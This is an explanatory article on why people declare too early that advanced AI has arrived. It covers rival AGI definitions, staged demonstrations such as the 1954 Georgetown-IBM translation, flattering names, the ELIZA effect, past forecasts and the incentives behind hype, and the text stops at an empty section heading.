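# Declaring too early that advanced AI has arrived: how it happens, what it costs, and what a true arrival would mean

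## What it means to say that advanced AI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed definition or test for it. Even so, researchers, companies and journalists have repeatedly said since the 1950s that machines with human-level intelligence existed or soon would. A declaration of arrival is a public statement that advanced AI exists now. "Advanced AI" here may mean AGI, transformative AI (AI whose effects on the economy and society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution) or superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field).

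Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that people who say AGI is here and people who say it is decades away often argue from much the same evidence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion to speakers who use different definitions without saying that they differ, so the definitions have to come first.

### Where the term came from

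The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over in almost any industrial or military operation that needs a human mind. Few people noticed. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the phrase and learned of Gubrud's article only some years later.

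The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) was partly a complaint. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's work. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks no general intelligence exists, artificial or natural. If she is right, declaring that AGI has arrived is confused rather than premature. Goertzel agrees that no real system is totally general but holds that some are more general than others, which is enough for most of the definitions below.

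### The main kinds of definition

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote the best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do most paid work better than people and do it largely on its own. The company has not kept to this wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans" instead, which leaves out work and autonomy, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

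In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems on generality (how many kinds of task a system can handle) and performance (how well it handles them). They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's written English only with that of fluent English speakers. They also sort rival definitions of AGI into their levels.

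| Level of general AI | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Rival definitions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: today's language models are already general |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg: the cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
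| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Superintelligence |

Depending on the speaker, "AGI" can mean a machine that barely beats an unskilled person or one that beats 99 in 100 skilled people. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging" and found no public system that was "Competent". They did not settle which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess the share is very high but below 100%.

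*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring AI systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult. It uses a psychological theory of human abilities to divide this standard into ten parts, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10%. A total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, which the total alone doesn't show. The paper adds that the score measures "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI and does not directly predict automation.

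In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then at Google, argues that all such scores fail to measure intelligence if they count only skill, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. When a person plays chess well, observers can infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. They can't infer the same of a program whose makers supplied the skill. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns a range of new tasks, given how much they differ from what it has met before, how much it knew at the start and how much practice it had. By this definition, if two systems reach the same score and one needed a thousandth of the practice, that one is more intelligent. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of coloured-grid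 puzzles that should need little prior knowledge. Not everyone accepts it as a test of generality. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it "so specific and weird" in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

Other people define advanced AI by its effects. METR's *AGI*, an explainer from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes two such thresholds, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, admitted that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone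 (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it far from obvious what change on that scale would look like. One clear advantage of the idea, which Todd brings out in *Do we already have AGI?*, is that it would include a system that transformed society by being superb at scientific research, even if it were useless at most other jobs. The drawback is that effects show only after people have put a system to use, so anyone who calls a model transformative on the day of its release is making a prediction.

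Definitions of superintelligence also vary in strictness. Morris and colleagues require a system to outperform every individual human across a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires it to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Under the paper's definition, AGI needs only to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. The paper describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". In ordinary talk, people tend to ignore the large difference between AGI and superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, treats the two terms as synonyms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or are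 asking whether the machine is conscious.

### Results, forecasts, declarations and warnings

"It solved this problem" describes a result that one system achieved under particular conditions, and other people can check it. Checking may reveal problems. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, answered more than a quarter of the questions in a very hard mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), but Science News notes that OpenAI had helped fund the benchmark and had access to the test data. This is a dispute about facts that more testing can settle.

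The wording of a forecast can matter as much as the forecaster's view of the technology. In surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but put even odds on the full automation of labour only by 2116. The two questions sound nearly the same to a lay reader. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over dates to differing definitions.

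To declare that advanced AI has arrived is to make a claim about the present. Supporting it takes results, a definition, and an argument that the results satisfy the definition. The argument is the easiest part to leave out, but stating it lets readers follow a disagreement and take a side. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig supplied one in 2023. They held that generality makes a system an AGI, and that language models had it because they could deal with many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code without being reliably correct is not yet good enough at coding for that skill to count.

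A warning about AI can require much less evidence than a declaration that AGI has arrived. Someone who warns that AI could help people build biological weapons need not believe that AGI exists, or even that the harm is likely. A 10% chance of a disaster can justify expensive precautions, but a 10% chance that AGI exists is far too low to justify announcing it. A warning is also not refuted just because the danger has not yet appeared. Todd worries that early declarations weaken warnings, because people who hear that AGI is already here and see life going on as before may conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

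Real statements often combine declarations with forecasts. According to Musser, OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. The word "may" qualifies both the declaration and the forecast, and it is hard to say what observation would prove the statement wrong.

### What makes a declaration premature

A declaration is premature if the evidence available when someone made it does not support it, even if it later proves true. Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on the definition. A speaker who says "AGI, by which I mean the Emerging level" needs relatively little evidence and may well have it. If the speaker says only "AGI", listeners have to supply their own definition, and it is fair to ask whether the evidence supports what a reasonable listener will take the word to mean. Sceptics make the reverse mistake if they dismiss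 a carefully limited claim because it fails a stricter test that the speaker never mentioned.

Some declarations that advanced AI has arrived are false on every serious definition. Calling Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, an AGI in 1997 would have been one example, because it played chess exceptionally well but could do nothing else. Claims about general-purpose chatbots are seldom false on every definition, since even the chatbots of 2023 met the loosest one.

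A claim that advanced AI has arrived can mislead people when it is true under a weak definition but they assume a strong one. Suppose the maker of an office assistant called Quill tests it on 400 varied cognitive tasks, none longer than an hour, and it beats the median skilled adult on 372 of them, or 93%. When it works alone on jobs that take a week, it finishes 3 in 10. It can learn an unfamiliar card game, but it needs 50,000 practice hands to play as well as a person does after 50.

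| Definition | What Quill does | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Generality (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Handles an open-ended range of tasks | Yes |
| "Competent" level (Morris and colleagues) | Beats the median skilled adult on 93% of tasks | Yes |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Fails most week-long jobs without a supervisor | No |
| Efficient learning (Chollet), with a person as the standard | Needs 1,000 times as much practice | No |

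The maker announces that AGI has arrived, with the "Competent" level in mind. An investor who knows OpenAI's charter concludes that machines can now do most paid work, and a newspaper reader pictures a superintelligence. Nobody has lied. (A critic could also contest the second "yes", because hour-long tasks may be a poor sample of what people value in real life, and the choice of tasks is exactly what the DeepMind framework leaves open.)

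Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a stylised version of a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim met a definition based on task performance but failed three others, including the ten-ability score and Chollet's measure. It could not be judged on the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The exercise is more an illustration than a finding, because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. A practical remedy is to include the strength of the claim in the label, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) does with "weak", "partial" and "full" AGI.

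A declaration can also be a lucky guess. If a company announces AGI in March after one staged demonstration, and outside testers confirm the claim in November under a demanding definition, the March announcement was true but premature. The distinction matters for the company's next announcement, because listeners will probably trust it more, even though being right by luck doesn't make the company more reliable.

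Finally, a claim may be true of what a system can do but not of how reliably it does it in use. Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by what a system can do, not by whether anyone has deployed it, since laws or safety concerns might keep a capable machine out of service. That seems reasonable, but it leaves out reliability in use. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in most people's hands, because writing good instructions for it was hard. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time would look nearly perfect in a demonstration of any single step, but it would complete a 50-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.98^50), if errors are independent and it does not catch its own.

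### What hangs on the claim

The definition of AGI matters because people act on it. Musser writes that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment, and an employer who believes that a machine can do most paid work has a reason to stop hiring. Some contracts use the term, and at least one safety promise depends on it. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That is a forecast, so the promise should take effect before anyone declares that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones argues, without offering measurements, that whoever sets the definition also decides when people can say "we have arrived", and therefore when valuations move and regulation begins. Lawmakers have the hardest version of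 the problem because they must write one law for everybody. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible".

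## How a limited result becomes a claim of general intelligence

Speakers who declare that advanced AI has arrived without arguing that the result meets a definition usually rely on something weaker: a demonstration with carefully chosen inputs, a flattering name, a conversation that feels human, or the assumption that a first step shows how far off the goal is. The best-documented early case is a 1954 demonstration of machine translation.

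### The selected demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English a few seconds later. Leon Dostert and Paul Garvin of Georgetown University had designed the linguistic side. The story made the front page of the next day's New York Times. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported that the system had a vocabulary of only 250 words but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words it could store. Another newspaper's headline was "Robot brain translates Russian into King's English". Dostert forecast that machines might be translating in important fields of several languages within five years, perhaps three.

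Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, used the designers' later accounts to work out what the computer had done. Garvin listed 49 sentences, though IBM had spoken of more than sixty. The dictionary held 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules determined which equivalent the computer printed and in what order, and numerical codes on the dictionary entries triggered the rules.

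The Russian verb *yavlyayetsya*, for example, can mean "appears" or "constitutes". The computer chose between them by checking the code on the preceding word. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". "Understanding" carried the code for "constitutes", which gave a sentence about international understanding as a factor in politics. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the subject is "science", but the designers put the code on "compounds" because that word was next to the verb. The method worked because they knew which sentences were coming, and it would have mistranslated a sentence calling Vladimir an important factor.

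The test sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins judges that the chemistry sentences had some generality, since a larger dictionary would have produced more of the form "X is produced from Y". The sentences on general topics depended on codes the designers had written for the occasion. Newspapers preferred the sentences on general topics because their readers could judge them more easily, so the most widely quoted translations had the least generality.

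Reporters mentioned that the system had only 250 words and six rules. Dostert compared the event to the Wright brothers' first flight and warned that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one back. But a small vocabulary seems easy to fix by adding words. Dostert guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or about 17 times the rules for 80 times the vocabulary. Newspaper readers had no way to see the more serious limit, which was that the designers had fitted the rules to the sentences being demonstrated. The demonstration brought Georgetown money from the Central Intelligence Agency, initially some $400,000 over three years. The enlarged team examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

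A small demonstration can still be good evidence. By 1956 a Soviet group had a translation system with only 952 English words, but its designers kept the grammar separate from the dictionary and recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective. According to Hutchins, this design made the system easy to extend to new subjects.

The choice of sentences for the 1954 demonstration also distorted a US government committee's review of the field in 1966, before funders cut their support. The committee compared the 1954 output with raw output from newer Georgetown systems and found the newer translations worse, but it didn't account for the old system having been shown only on sentences its designers had picked. The simplest protection is to let outsiders choose the inputs. At a conference in Teddington in 1961, a different team showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda*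 but refused to try any other Russian text, and Hutchins calls that demonstration a clear deception.

### The flattering name

The name a programmer gives a piece of code can greatly affect what people believe the code does, even though it has no effect on how the code works. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for labels such as "UNDERSTAND", which describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his remedy, which is for the programmer to call the main loop "G0034" instead and then try to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

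Suppose a program reads "Ann gave the book to Ben", matches it to a stored pattern and saves three nouns and a verb. When asked who has the book, it prints "Ben". If the author named the routine UNDERSTAND, they can write that the program understands the story and then answers questions about it. If they named it G0034, they have to write that G0034 matched a sentence to a pattern, and readers will want to know what happens when a sentence has no matching pattern. The experiment is the same, but calling the routine UNDERSTAND assumes what the experiment was supposed to test.

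McDermott also ridiculed researchers who describe the faults of a program's first version as though that were the same as writing the second. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that this can hold back further research because the problem now looks solved. McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself. In the closing remarks of his 1976 paper, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he adds that other fields probably have faults as bad.

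Some tests also have names that overstate what they measure. Mitchell lists the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" and the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" among benchmarks on which machines had beaten the human scores. Headlines followed, such as CNN's "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". But machines could score well on many of these tests by picking up statistical regularities in the questions, and even a high score earned without such shortcuts would have covered only a narrow part of what people mean by reading.

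LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine words that have both a narrow technical meaning and a rich everyday one. They coin "glosslighting" for using such a word for its everyday force while keeping the option of retreating to the technical meaning when someone objects. One of their examples is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper's title states that the method elicits reasoning, but its text puts "reasoning" in quotation marks and leaves open whether the model is actually doing it. Another example is "agent", which to most people means somebody who forms intentions and acts on them. In an AI product, an agent may be a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

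LaCroix and colleagues do not claim that speakers always intend to mislead. A company, a journalist or a researcher can have an honest reason to prefer the livelier word. Their paper is a philosophical analysis and does not measure how many readers come away with a false belief, so the size of the effect remains unclear. A deflating description also does not show that a system is weak. "A loop that generates text and calls other software" describes both an agent that fails at everything and one that finishes a week's work unaided. McDermott's renaming test is useful here because it can support a word such as "agent" or "reasoning" as well as undermine it. The person applying the test removes the word, looks at what the system did on tasks its makers had not chosen, and then judges whether the word is justified.

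### Reading a mind into fluent text

People have long treated language as the best outward sign of thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Descartes, who thought a machine might produce particular words in response to particular stimuli but could not arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations that people handle. Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950 rests on a similar idea. A questioner exchanges typed messages on any subject with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. The questioning in the famous cases was narrower, which weakens the inference from language to thought.

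In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, changed "my" to "your" and put what remained into a stock reply. A user who typed "I am unhappy" might get a question about how long she had been unhappy. If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can say such things without knowing anything about the world. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. People's readiness to credit a simple program with understanding is now called the "ELIZA effect".

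In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its bad English and gaps in knowledge, much as the role of therapist had excused ELIZA's limitations. In five-minute typed conversations, 10 of 30 judges took it for a human, one more than the organisers' pass mark of 30%. That figure came from Turing's guess that, in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. He had not proposed it as the standard for a thinking machine.

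Modern language models do far better on the test, but results still don't closely track ability. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a more careful version in which each judge spoke to a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a certain kind of young person. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, without such instructions, 21%. The judges were not mainly detecting competence, since GPT-4o could write software and ELIZA could only rearrange sentences.

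In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's conversational language model, LaMDA, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. His job was to check whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful text, and he published an edited transcript as evidence for his claim. Google said that its reviewers had found no support for it, and later dismissed him. Sentience bears on moral status, which is whether a being's interests count for their own sake. It is a separate question from general intelligence, since a mouse is probably sentient and a chess computer that beats everyone may not be.

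In the transcript, Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. The writer Janelle Shane then asked a similar model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel, and got a cheerful account of running and jumping about. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing would probably produce this kind of testimony whether or not it was sentient. If it would claim feelings 90% of the time in both cases, the claim should not change an observer's opinion. LaMDA could still have had feelings, but evidence about them would have to come from something other than its own claims.

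Fluent text is better evidence of ability when a reader can check what it says. If a model writes a program and the program runs, for example, the observer doesn't have to decide whether the model "understood" the request.

### Extrapolating from a first step

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's "perceptron", a simple ancestor of today's neural networks. Simulated on an IBM 704 computer, it learned to tell left from right after about fifty attempts. The New York Times, as quoted by Mitchell, reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

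The mathematics shows how little the demonstration could support that. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. When it gets an example wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, the perceptron answers "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > b.

Suppose a perceptron with two inputs, weights w₁ and w₂, and threshold b must answer "yes" only when exactly one input is 1. It must answer "no" when both inputs are 0, so b cannot be negative. It must answer "yes" when either input alone is 1, so w₁ > b and w₂ > b. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2b, and 2b is at least b because b is not negative. The perceptron will therefore also answer "yes" when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. No training can fix this, because no suitable weights exist. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described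 limits of this kind in a 1969 book.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the general mistake the "first-step fallacy". He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whose job at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951 had been to survey the prospects for machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that AI research moves along a continuous line towards human-level intelligence, so that any improvement in a program must bring that goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Even if the monkey climbed a taller tree every year, its steady improvement would not show that it could eventually get there.

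The objection shows only that progress on one task needs some further argument before it counts as progress towards a distant goal. Such an argument may exist. The perceptron is an awkward example for both sides. Neural networks with many layers, which escape the limit above, now talk, write and recognise images, so part of the Navy's list came true some sixty years later. But this happened after researchers had found better training methods and had far more data and faster chips, and the perceptron's ability to tell left from right was no evidence that it would.

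LaCroix and colleagues compare the 1958 report with a much later article from the same newspaper, which called the program AlphaZero humankind's "first glimpse of an awesome new kind of intelligence". AlphaZero played chess, shogi and Go superbly but could do nothing else.

Mitchell blames overconfidence in AI on four fallacies, the first of which is that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Another is wishful naming. A third is that what people find hard must be hard for machines. Google DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", but the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is far harder for a computer. People overlook the difficulty of tasks like charades because they are least aware of what their minds do best. The remaining fallacy is that intelligence is entirely in the brain, so a large enough computer with the right software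 could reproduce it without a body.

Five years later, some of Mitchell's four arguments have held up better than others. One of her examples of first-step talk was a description of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence". That description now looks fair, at least by the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-3's successors have scored increasingly well. Models without bodies have also gone further in mathematics and programming than her argument about embodiment suggested, though it may still hold for physical work. Her point about hard and easy tasks has held up better. It fits GPT-5's results on the same scale, where the model excelled at mathematics but could not store new long-term memories, something a small child does all day.

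### The record of forecasts

People who extrapolate from early steps usually give a date, which makes their judgement easier to check. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology to take the form of programs.

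Simon's most famous forecast, that machines would within twenty years do any work a man can do, is usually dated to 1965. Mitchell cites it to a 1960 book by Simon, which would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Another popular example comes from 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed. His 1967 book is a safer source, and it is also bold.

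| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer is world chess champion | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1968 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Claude Shannon, 1961: something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971–76 | Missed |
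| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |
| Shane Legg, 2008: machines pass human level | Mid-2020s | In dispute; depends on the definition |

A table like this is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because people remember and repeat the embarrassing quotations. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied forecasts more systematically. They collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and compared the dates with one another, across types of forecaster, and with older predictions that had already failed. Experts contradicted each other considerably. Experts and laypeople alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. If forecasters in 1960 and in 2000 both say "about twenty years", the number depends more on what feels reasonable to say than on the technology.

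Armstrong and Sotala's most quotable finding, that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to the way they had built and read a spreadsheet, and both men agreed with her. The main clue, which appears in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, was that their public dataset did not separate experts from non-experts. The correction removes one reason for thinking that experts' knowledge is worthless in forecasting, though it does not show that they forecast well.

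People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date, which biases the sample of published predictions. In the early 1970s the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked several dozen researchers when they expected human-level machines, and most chose fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted that whole survey as a single prediction. So the usual story that the entire field expected success soon in the 1960s and 1970s may describe only its most confident members.

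AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds two plausible sources of bias towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and publishers are more likely to print optimistic predictions. Its overall guess is that AI forecasts are less reliable than many other kinds but still fairly informative. Armstrong and Sotala, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later examined five well-known predictions in detail, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, and Dreyfus's criticism of AI. Armstrong reports in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

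### Late successes and the case for scale

Several of the old forecasts eventually came true. Those about chess and the theorem did so nearly thirty years late. Dostert predicted machine translation within three to five years, and it took about fifty, if the free online translators of the mid-2000s count. In 1954 one reporter imagined a future machine translating a sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework, which a current language model can do routinely. Anyone who took the early failures as proof that machines could never do these things was wrong, and critics have also made failed forecasts. But a lender or a government that acted on Dostert's date would have gained little from his forecast coming true in 2006.

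The better reply is that some recent extrapolation rests on measurement. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When data and computing power were plentiful, the loss L fell with the number of adjustable parameters N roughly as

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant. A model with ten times the parameters has about 16% less loss, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI later predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Rosenblatt's demonstration offered nothing comparable, and neither did Dostert's guess about 100 rules.

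Sceptical expectations did badly in the same years. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned on several AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022. It was about 50%. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had thought that human-level understanding of documents mostly needed bigger networks, and Mitchell quoted him as an example of misplaced faith in hardware. His prediction looks much better now than it did in 2021, though his 2016 forecast about radiologists does not.

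The scaling curve predicts a model's loss but not which abilities it will have. Two models with nearly the same loss can differ in whether they can plan a week's work, and the formula includes no threshold for L at which a system becomes generally intelligent. Each further 16% cut in loss also requires another tenfold increase in model size. Anyone who uses the curve to support a claim about AGI still has to show which abilities improve as loss falls, and then which definition of AGI those abilities satisfy.

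## Who gains by declaring early

A company that declares that AGI has arrived gets attention within hours and perhaps investment within weeks. If it is wrong, the harm comes years later and falls largely on other people. This difference in timing is much of the reason companies keep making these declarations after so many have proved wrong, and they can do so without anybody lying. Funders tend to back researchers who sincerely expect to succeed over those who voice doubts, so optimists end up running the laboratories and talking to the press.

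### Promises that call for larger promises

Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations keep many technical ventures going, especially before there is a product, when nobody has shown that the technology is useful and somebody has to keep paying for it. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced this line of research in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. One of its co-authors, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente, had described the central mechanism in his 1993 doctoral thesis.

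In van Lente's account, a promise turns into a requirement. Suppose a researcher tells a funder that machines could soon understand speech. If the funder accepts, the possibility becomes a contract milestone with a date, and other people start planning around that date. When the results fall short, the researcher has staff to pay and needs a second grant, which is hard to ask for while offering less than last time.

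The roboticist Hans Moravec told the historian Daniel Crevier that his colleagues' first promises to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for much of American AI research in the 1960s and 1970s, had been much too optimistic. What they delivered fell well short, but in their next proposal they felt they couldn't "promise less than in the first one, so they promised more". Moravec said that some DARPA officials eventually lost patience and decided to teach the researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

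Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, gave a similar account in 1982. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes him as saying that researchers "found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce. Both men were speaking from memory, so comparing successive proposals to the agency would be a better test. Still, they worked at different institutions, and Winston said this during a boom, when it did not help his field raise money.

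Drew McDermott, who had mocked flattering names for programs, chaired a panel in 1984 at which senior researchers warned that expectations had again risen too high. He wanted the field to discipline itself. This is hard because an exaggeration helps one proposal, while disappointed funders cut money for the whole field. A careful researcher may lose a grant to a rival who exaggerates and then face the same cuts.

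Failure also does less damage to a broad promise than to a narrow one, a point that *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes using later work by van Lente and colleagues. If a new kind of insulin doesn't work, its makers have little else to offer. But if a machine that was promised to have *general* intelligence disappoints as a translator, its makers can still say it may succeed as a programmer or a scientist.

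### Laboratories, chip makers and investors

A laboratory has the most to gain from a declaration. It can attract investment, recruits who want to work on something historic, and customers who fear falling behind. Small companies adjust their claims to suit their funders. In a conference abstract published by STS Italia (2025), an ethnographer who worked in Silicon Valley between 2022 and 2024 describes AI and cryptocurrency founders who often changed their story as investors' interests shifted. The abstract calls their claims "weakly held beliefs", which seems to place them between conviction and fraud. Founders of new companies can change their story easily because few people remember their earlier claims.

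A false declaration hurts a laboratory when customers find that the product can't do the work, or when the next investors ask harder questions. Even then, the laboratory can often say that the system met its own definition. It may also have reasons to keep quiet, since a declaration can lead to regulation and some contracts attach consequences to the term.

Chip makers benefit from a belief in AGI whichever laboratory proves right, because all the laboratories buy chips. They also get paid on delivery, long before anyone knows whether the resulting model is AGI. They lose money if the belief proves wrong and orders stop. In the 1980s, several companies sold computers built for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Their market collapsed in 1987, partly because of broken promises and partly because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and nearly as fast. A chip maker takes on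 more of the risk if it also invests in its customers, as Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would do with OpenAI.

Venture capitalists can be wrong most of the time and still make money. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, 19 of them fail completely, and the last returns 40 times the money. The fund has turned $100 million into $200 million. An investor with those odds cares much more about missing the one success than about believing 19 false claims. Some investors can also sell their shares at a higher price before anyone has tested the technology properly, leaving the loss to a later buyer. Belsunces Gonçalves says that venture capitalists explicitly encourage founders to overpromise. They have a financial motive to do so, though his paper does not count how many do.

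### Journalists, politicians and critics

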